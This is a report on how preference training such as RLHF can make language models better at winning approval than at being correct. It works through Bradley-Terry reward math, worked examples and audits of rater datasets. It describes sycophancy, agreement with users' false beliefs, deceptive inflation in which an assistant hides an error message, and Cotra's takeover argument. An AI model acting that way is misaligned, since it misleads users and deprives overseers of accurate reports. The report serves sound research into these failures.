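# Why social approval skills may outpace task competence in preference-trained language models

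## How human preferences become a training signal

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to be useful in conversation, partly using human judgements. People compare two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Such methods are called preference training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

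Preference training exists because, for many requests, nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks which is better. No rule settles that, so training relies on human choices instead. But it also relies on them for questions that do have a right answer. A rater, meaning anyone who chooses between answers or scores them, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user, can quickly see that an answer is friendly, fluent and confident, but checking whether it is correct may take an hour. If raters reward what they can easily see, models may get better at winning approval than at doing the task.

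### The pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. The pretrained model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law.

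Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to respond to a prompt by answering it, through imitating good example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later developers built on. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. They called the final model InstructGPT.

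The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. For each pair, the data include only the prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected, without the rater's reasons. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes all the answers are wrong.

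Raters also disagree with each other. OpenAI's contractors picked the same answer as one another 72.6% of the time. Their choices depend on what the developer tells them to value. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those.

A second model, the reward model, now learns to predict the raters' choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), then

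P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. It is about 1.31 if the rejected answer leads by one point and 0.31 if the chosen answer does.

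Suppose a user believes that antibiotics will cure a cold. Answer A agrees in a kind and reassuring way, while Answer B says curtly that antibiotics do not work on viruses. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting scores put A one point ahead. The gap would be the same if those 73 had chosen A for its accuracy or its length, because the formula has no term for the reason behind a vote. The reward model can only infer the reason from features of the text that correlate with winning. In OpenAI's project, the reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters who had supplied its training data and 69.6% of those made by other raters, which is close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another.

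In the last step, the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, which keeps the method cheap but also makes it risky, because the score is only an estimate of what raters would choose. If training optimizes the score too hard, the model produces text that scores well but that readers judge to be poor. Lambert's examples include repeated phrases, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong.

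Developers therefore limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model that maximizes

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it grows as the model shifts probability onto answers that were rare before training. The number β sets the optimization pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. When β is small, drift is penalized heavily, so the model stays close to where it began. The score outweighs this penalty when β is large.

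Best-of-N sampling can apply the same pressure without further training. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user receives only the one that the reward model scores highest. Increasing N strengthens the pressure, as increasing β does.

### Other sources of the signal

Three variations on this process matter for the rest of this report. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. With AI feedback, another language model replaces the human raters, often following a list of written principles. Verifiable rewards replace opinion with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum matches the known result.

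Current models mix these sources. Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint training stage that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the kind of task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and states that the later training stages aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits a written constitution. Neither account gives enough information to tell how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from raters. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data is not public for the leading models generally.

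The mix of reward signals tends to depend on the task. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Code and mathematics have such outcomes, but advice, consolation and most writing don't. Some developers now use rubrics as a middle option, where a language model grades each response against a list of criteria for that prompt. Those criteria can include an engaging tone as well as correct facts.

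AI feedback does not obviously remove the problem either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. If the model choosing between responses overrates confident prose, it will do so consistently.

### Approval, competence, sycophancy and warmth

Approval skill is the ability to produce answers that people rate highly, whether or not they are accurate. Task competence is the ability to produce answers or work that is correct by a standard independent of the rater's impression, such as whether a program runs or a translation preserves the original's meaning. The two overlap a great deal because people often like answers for being correct.

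The InstructGPT results show how hard it is to tell how much of a preference rate comes from task competence and how much from skill at winning approval. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Some of that preference clearly reflected competence. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarizing, InstructGPT models invented material in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Yet preference training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining task back in, and raters' preferences stayed about the same.

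Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or deferring to a user when the facts do not warrant it. Researchers define it differently. Shapira and colleagues use a narrow definition that is fairly easy to measure: agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test that requires three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift damages the answer's honesty or rigour, for instance by leaving out a correction. An answer can count as sycophantic under this test without containing a false sentence. Sycophancy rates from studies with such different definitions are not comparable.

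Warmth is a style that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent. Li and colleagues are explicit that warmth, politeness and empathy do not count as sycophancy by themselves. Imagine a user who has lost half their savings and writes that a 50% gain next year will put everything right. A warm answer without sycophancy might read:

> I'm sorry, that's a horrible year. Unfortunately, a 50% gain won't get you all the way back. If you had 100 and lost half, you'd have 50, and a 50% gain would bring you to 75. You'd need to double what's left to recover fully. Would it help to go through what a realistic recovery might look like?

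The answer acknowledges the loss and still corrects the arithmetic, so it is warm without being sycophantic. An answer can also be sycophantic without any warmth, such as "Correct. A 50% gain restores the original balance." A study showing that raters like warm answers therefore does not show that they like sycophantic ones.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The idea that preference-trained models learn to please faster than they learn to be right contains four claims:

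1. Raters favour approval over correctness when the two conflict.
2. Reward models learn this from the raters' choices.
3. Optimization enlarges it.
4. The resulting models gain approval skill faster than task competence.

Large records of raters' past choices show which features of an answer go along with winning on real requests. But a friendly answer may also be longer or clearer, or come from a better model, so researchers cannot tell from the records alone what swayed the rater. They can find out with experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed, though these usually use fewer and more artificial questions. Raters could easily favour friendly answers in some fields and not in others. A programmer who runs the code from a friendly answer, for example, quickly finds out if it does not work.

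Reward models are easier to examine than people because they can score any text on demand. A researcher can take a user's false claim, write some answers that agree with it and some that correct it, and compare the scores. The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, for a single prompt. It may differ from the bias of individual raters. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a reward model can be more accurate than a typical rater, but a bias that most raters share remains.

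Shapira and colleagues prove conditions under which optimization increases sycophancy. They stress that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. The effect can also be tested directly by training a model, or applying best-of-N, at increasing optimization pressure and measuring sycophancy at each level. A biased reward may do little damage if the model is kept close to its starting point. Deployed systems, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025, show the whole process at full scale, but too many things change at once to isolate one cause.

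The claim about speed is the hardest to test, because both abilities must be measured on the same models and they have no common unit. A ten-point gain in preference rate is not the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on a coding test. The claim also does not follow from the other three claims. Even if raters are biased, reward models copy their bias and optimization enlarges it, competence might still grow faster, because other parts of training train it directly. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on a single set of software tasks raised an already strong model from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering benchmark. A model could also pick up much of its social skill before any rater has made a choice, because pretraining text is full of people consoling, persuading and flattering one another.

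## The theoretical argument that approval is easier to learn than correctness

Raters can judge tone much more quickly than correctness, so their choices reflect tone in almost every comparison but reflect accuracy only when they checked the answer or already knew the subject. A reward model trained on these choices therefore gets a much stronger signal about tone than about accuracy.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made a version of this argument before ChatGPT existed, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. It is harder to learn by trial and error how to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure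 and goals that aren't, since it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for the easy ones. The essay is more about companies and governments than chatbots, but its argument closely fits preference training, where the easy measurement is a person's approval.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, compared the rater to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. In this analogy, from *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the child can interview candidates and watch them work, but cannot tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. One kind of candidate, the "Sycophant", does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. (The word is stronger here than in most research on chatbots. It means a model that single-mindedly pursues approval, not one that sometimes agrees with a false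 claim.)

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022), a later essay, applies the point to grading. When evaluators are wrong and the model knows better, honesty predictably earns a lower reward than telling them what they believe. A model may also put its effort where evaluators will notice it, for example by improving a supply chain's daily efficiency while neglecting its resilience to rare shortages. More careful evaluators help, but the model still has an incentive to exploit whatever they miss. Cotra also argues that such training could end in an AI takeover, but that conclusion requires much stronger assumptions about the model's abilities and goals than the point about grading does.

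*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the checking problem mathematically. In its model, the rater sees only part of what an assistant did and fills in the rest from prior beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the assistant whose work looks best to this rater, which may not be the one that does the best work. In the paper's example, an assistant tries to install graphics drivers and fails. It can either leave the error message on the screen or discard it. A rater who takes a clean screen as good news will prefer an assistant that discards the message.

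Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the work looks better than it is. In overjustification, the assistant does worse work in order to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering its output with needlessly detailed logs. For cases where the same events always give the rater the same view, they prove that if the assistant favoured by RLHF is worse than the best possible one, it must show at least one of these failures. RLHF does favour the best possible assistant if the rater sees everything and chooses according to a formula like Bradley-Terry. It also does so if the rater knows exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasons perfectly from that, because such a rater would know how much to trust a clean screen. Lang and colleagues call this second case unrealistic.

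### Training as reweighting

These arguments explain why scores might favour the wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues work out what training then does with the scores. For any prompt, the distribution of answers that best balances a high average score against the penalty for drift is

new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, and Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. In this idealized form, training only makes some of the starting model's answers more common and others less common, so an answer that the starting model would never give stays at probability zero.

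The formula has no term for truth or agreement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the same reweighting and treats it as a benefit, assuming that the scores correctly reflect how acceptable each answer is. In that case, training makes acceptable answers more likely. The reweighting becomes a problem when the scores are consistently wrong in one direction.

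The formula is easiest to understand with only two possible answers, A and B. Take the odds of giving A, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Training multiplies these odds by e^(β × score gap). Under the Bradley-Terry model, e^(score gap) is exactly the odds that a rater picks A over B. So

new odds = old odds × (rater's odds)^β

At β = 1, a two-to-one preference among raters for A doubles the model's odds of giving A. At β = 5, it multiplies them by 32. Strong optimization can therefore turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. But the value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the optimization pressure, so doubling every score is equivalent to doubling β.

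### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree pleasantly or correct the user plainly. A rater compares the two answers. With probability *d*, the rater spots the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the rater goes by impression and picks the pleasant wrong answer 70% of the time.

If *d* is 0.2, the rater misses the error in 80% of comparisons, so the wrong answer wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. The odds are 56 to 44, or about 1.27, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of that, about 0.24. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreeing with the user by 1.27 to the fifth power, or about 3.3. A starting model that agrees 30% of the time has odds of 0.43. Training raises them to about 1.43, so the trained model agrees 59% of the time.

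| Chance of spotting the error | Wrong answer wins | Score gap in its favour | Agreement before training | Agreement after (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.24 | 30% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 42% | −0.32 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.24 | 2% | 6% |

Raters in the second row still miss most errors, yet training makes the model far more truthful. Training favours the truth once raters spot more than about 29% of errors (*d* ≈ 0.29), because they always choose the truthful answer when they spot an error and still choose it 30% of the time when they miss one. Even if they *always* chose the pleasant answer when they missed an error, they would only need to spot more than half of the errors for training to favour the truth. This is the best reason to doubt that imperfect checking must produce sycophancy. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on only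 about 30–40% of prompts.

The example also assumes that the wrong answer is more pleasant than the correction. If both are equally pleasant, raters who miss the error choose each equally often, so any chance of spotting it means the correction is chosen more often overall. In this example, a preference for warmth causes harm only if wrong answers tend to be warmer.

But an average detection rate can hide a problem. Suppose raters spot 75% of the errors on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average is 40%, as in the second row. Agreement falls to almost zero on the easy questions but climbs to 93% on the hard ones, where raters are least likely to notice the errors. Overall, agreement rises from 30% to about 46% instead of falling to 8%.

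In the same setup, approval can be easier to learn in the sense that it takes fewer comparisons. Suppose two answers are equally pleasant but one is wrong, and raters who miss the error choose at random. If raters spot 20% of errors (*d* = 0.2), the correct answer wins 60% of the time. Suppose also that when two answers are equally accurate, the more pleasant one wins 70% of the time. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from chance takes roughly four times as many comparisons as distinguishing a 70% win rate. With the same amount of data, a reward model would therefore learn what raters find pleasant much more reliably than what is true. That advantage disappears if raters spot 40% of errors, because the correct answer then also wins 70% of the time.

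### Why a confident model resists

The third row of the table starts from a model that rarely agrees with the false belief, and training changes it much less. Shapira and colleagues give the exact size of the change:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. The sign depends only on which average is larger. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when the model agrees 30% of the time and about 0.02 when it agrees 2% of the time. Training therefore has very little agreement to amplify in a model that knows the answer and gives it regardless of what the user believes.

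This protection is limited, since agreement in the third row is still three times as common as before, and at a β of just over 16 that model would agree half the time. The factor also slows improvement as much as decline. If a model agrees 98% of the time, training it at β = 5 on the raters who spot 40% of errors only lowers agreement to 91%, even though their choices favour the truth. Preference training can make correct answers more common only if the model already produces them sometimes, and on a hard question it may hardly ever do so.

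Best-of-N sampling behaves differently because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the wrong answer in the example scores higher, whether by 0.01 or by ten, the user gets the correct answer only when all N draws are correct. For a model that agrees 30% of the time, all five draws are correct in 17% of cases when N = 5, so agreement rises to 83%. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which, unlike their formula for training, describes the actual sampling procedure exactly.

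### Many possible answers

A real prompt has countless possible answers, and those that agree with the user vary in tact and recklessness. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the average amount of any behaviour by the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between that behaviour and e^(β × score), divided by Z. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement with false beliefs therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(β × score) than other answers.

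When β is small, agreement rises if the agreeing answers have a higher mean score than the correcting ones, meaning that the reward tilt is positive. The tilt comes from mixed pairs, in which raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each mixed pair, the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer is the score gap that Bradley-Terry would need to explain their choices. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. It equals the reward tilt if Bradley-Terry describes the raters exactly.

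Because the statistic averages log-odds rather than votes, raters can prefer agreement most of the time without creating a positive tilt. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and each beats the correction 60% of the time. The tenth is reckless, perhaps telling a diabetic to stop taking insulin, and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are about 0.41 for each mild answer and −4.6 for the reckless one, so the average is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority for agreement is, unless it is unanimous.

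The negative tilt in this example offers little safety, though, because it determines the direction of change only while β stays below about 0.1. Under stronger pressure, mild answers replace the reckless ones, but the average still includes the reckless answers long after training has removed them. At β = 5, agreement rises from 30% to 75%.

Rare high scores can have a similar effect. In a variation on a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every correction scores 1 and agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred, which scores 10. Correction therefore has the higher average score. Agreement starts at 30%, falls to 27% at β = 0.3, then rises to 39% at 0.5 and 97% at 1. So a test that compares only average scores can miss rare, high-scoring answers that strong optimization will find, such as an unusually charming way of agreeing.

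### A penalty for agreement

If optimization amplifies agreement, a developer could subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that does the job. Whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, its score goes down by

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or by nothing if this number is negative. In the first row of the table, λ is 0.24, the same as the score gap, and the trained model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty does not make the model any less sycophantic than it was at the start. Among all the models that agree no more often than the starting one, it yields the model closest, in KL divergence, to what uncorrected training would have produced. The rest of the preference signal stays in place. Since a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, the authors also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

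The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false. The raters in the worked example failed to notice this. Penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Less knowledge might be enough. According to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), in a simplified setting, a mechanism that flags the questions where feedback is biased is sufficient to recover the correct direction of preference. Developers would still need a way to build that mechanism.

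Detecting agreement is also difficult, because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it emphasizes or leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that training against it may exploit them. For example, a model might stop saying "you're right" but still leave out the correction. They cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they did not train a model with their own penalty.

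Even a perfect detector would leave other biases in place. The correction does not change the relative probabilities of two answers that both agree with the user, or of two that both correct the user, so if the reward model overrates confident prose, it will continue to do so. Lamparth and colleagues show that penalizing a single trait can make another problem worse. When they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers, its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and did worse on open-ended trivia questions, though not on a multiple-choice test. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

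They also prove that scoring a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a fix has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, the developer must examine what the newly trained model writes and track several traits at once. They surveyed 30 published fixes and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that the bias was gone. Their training experiment penalized length, so it suggests that penalizing agreement could have the same result but doesn't show that it would.

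### How well the assumptions hold

The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems only approximate these conditions. They also check what happens when Bradley-Terry does not fit the raters. In one example, raters prefer the first answer to the second 98% of the time, the second to the third 94% of the time, and the third to the first 64% of the time, a cycle that no single set of scores can reproduce. When they add a fourth answer, the raters' mixed-pair statistic favours agreement by 0.32, while the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

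The authors therefore prove a weaker guarantee, that the tilt is at least the mixed-pair statistic minus an allowance for the poor fit. If all the relevant win rates lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points in the fitted win rates makes this allowance 0.22, nearly as large as the 0.24 in the worked example. An error of three points would leave no guarantee. The theory is therefore much more reliable for strong biases than for slight ones.

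Limited data can tilt the reward toward features that raters do not prefer, whereas in the theory the tilt comes from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features, such as padding, correlated positively with the choices of trained preference models (0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12). The models had apparently learned accidental patterns in their training data, and better raters alone would not fix that. A measured reward tilt therefore does not by itself prove that raters prefer agreement.

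In theory, some conditions remove the gap. If a mechanical check scores the answers and measures correctness properly, agreeing with a false belief earns no reward. Shapira and colleagues regard any remaining tilt in such a system as a mistake in how someone specified the check. The gap also disappears if raters spot enough errors on each kind of question, if the starting model never gives the sycophantic answer, or if β is zero.

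The theory's formula treats every prompt as a separate problem, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one question affects its answers to others. According to Cotra, optimists expect this to help. If raters reward honest answers wherever they can check them, the simplest thing for the model to learn may be to answer honestly everywhere, even where raters are confused or mistaken. Pessimists doubt that honesty is the easiest pattern to learn. Cotra compares the problem to a network that is trained only on red examples of an object and learns to recognize the colour when its designers intended the shape. Agreeableness could spread in the same way, from questions where raters reward it to questions where they would have caught the error.

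## What records of human choices show

Some developers and research groups have published the choices their raters made. The records leave out the raters' reasons, so a researcher has to work out which answer was friendlier or more accurate, and whether the user was right.

### Which features went with winning

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. For example, when a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure of an answer, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They then looked for a cause in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had used to train its models.

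They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, humour and agreement with the user. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, each φ is the comparison on one feature, and each α is the weight of that feature when the others are equal. The result is a small reward model whose parts a person can read. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

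Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature, though in some of these runs an authoritative tone was a better predictor. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. An answer that agrees with a user's false belief therefore benefits from agreeing but loses the benefit of being truthful, and the net effect depends on which benefit is larger.

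No single feature moved the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. A shift of that size corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which was enough to raise agreement from 30% to 59% in the worked example above.

The bigger problem is that the agreement feature doesn't distinguish confirming a user's mistakes from meeting the user's needs. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user. A recipe that leaves out meat for a vegetarian agrees better with the user's preferences, and it is also a better answer. So the regression shows that raters like answers that fit the user, but not that they like to see the user's mistakes confirmed.

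### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict separately, with new choices. They collected 266 misconceptions, from the claim that the moon landing never happened to the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. A user states the misconception and receives a paragraph that either explains why it is wrong or agrees with it. To make the agreeing paragraphs persuasive, the researchers told a model to deceive its readers, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

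Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies, one correcting a misconception and one endorsing it, without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. When the truthful reply was a single line such as "I don't think that's right", the falsehood scored higher 95% of the time. That last figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, since a polished paragraph would probably score higher than a one-line reply whether or not it agreed with the user.

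The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their judgements more reliable, though some may have shared the misconceptions. Users judging replies to their own mistaken claims might do worse. However, the test was harder than ordinary use because its falsehoods had been selected from thousands of attempts at deception, which few assistants' replies are.

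### Mixed effects of optimization

Sharma and colleagues also optimized answers against the Claude 2 reward model and measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising a text more when the user likes it (feedback), changing an answer to match the user's guess (answer), and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem (mimicry).

Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. Since mimicry sycophancy fell in one case and rose in the other, its direction must also depend on the starting model, the prompts or the algorithm. In an older 52-billion-parameter model with a different reward model, reinforcement learning increased feedback and answer sycophancy and had no clear effect on mimicry sycophancy.

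The researchers then added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) consistently gave less sycophantic answers with these scores than with the ordinary ones. The reward model could therefore favour truthful answers more strongly than it did by default. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too.

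### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

A fair audit has to check whether the user's claims warranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader at Meta that does this in two steps. A language model first labels each of the user's claims, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The grader flags a reply as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

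To check the flag against human judgment, three authors labelled 299 replies, and the grader matched their majority label on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable. It also matched expert labels on 93% of a further 99 cases. But these checks cover only the yes-or-no flag, while the main results rest on the agreeability scale, which is less well supported. When three different language models acted as the grader, any two of them agreed on which reply in a pair was more agreeable, or that the replies tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

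The audit covers three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare replies from two models and vote. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

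| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, user open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Among comparisons that weren't ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The overall gaps stayed positive with each of the three grading models.

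Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account, in which raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and when the user's claim is invalid, the direction of the preference differs between datasets. Invalid claims are the most telling cases, because the simple account predicts that raters would prefer agreeable replies even there.

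The argument is good against the claim that people always prefer flattery, but they may still prefer it in some situations. The largest gap in the table, +23.4, is for Chatbot Arena users who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The −2.3 gap for Community Alignment is much less informative. The table includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category near that minimum, chance alone can move the gap by ten points.

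Raters modestly preferred replies flagged for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and had practically no preference in Community Alignment. When only one reply in a pair was flagged, it won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The effect looks smaller across all pairs. Pairs where only the preferred reply was flagged were more common than pairs where only the rejected reply was flagged by just 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small partly because both replies or neither were flagged in more than 80% of pairs, which therefore can't be used to measure how raters treat inappropriate agreement.

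Raters also dislike being corrected when they are right. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two replies wrongly challenged a user's correct claim, that reply lost about 74% of the time. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable response to assistants that argue with users without good reason.

### Advice without a right answer

The Meta audit depends on judging whether a claim is valid, which is difficult when someone asks how to deal with loneliness or an unreliable boyfriend. For such questions, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sociological idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to respect. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures how far a reply protects the user's face, for instance by offering sympathy without criticism or accepting a doubtful premise.

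One study used four measures to compare preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions instead of instructions. They were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it.

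Validation and indirectness are mostly matters of wording, while the other two measures concern the substance of the advice. These raters therefore rewarded a gentle manner, which is closer to warmth than to sycophancy, without detectably rewarding worse advice. On a larger set of advice questions, eight language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. If raters do not favour this tendency, it probably has another source. The comparison does not reflect human taste alone, because 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built with AI feedback.

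### When people judge answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the belief, or may hold the same belief and think the answer is correct.

People usually believe what they write in a prompt, so the second reason, a shared misconception, should be most common when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement author-coupled labelling, and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than labelling by independent raters.

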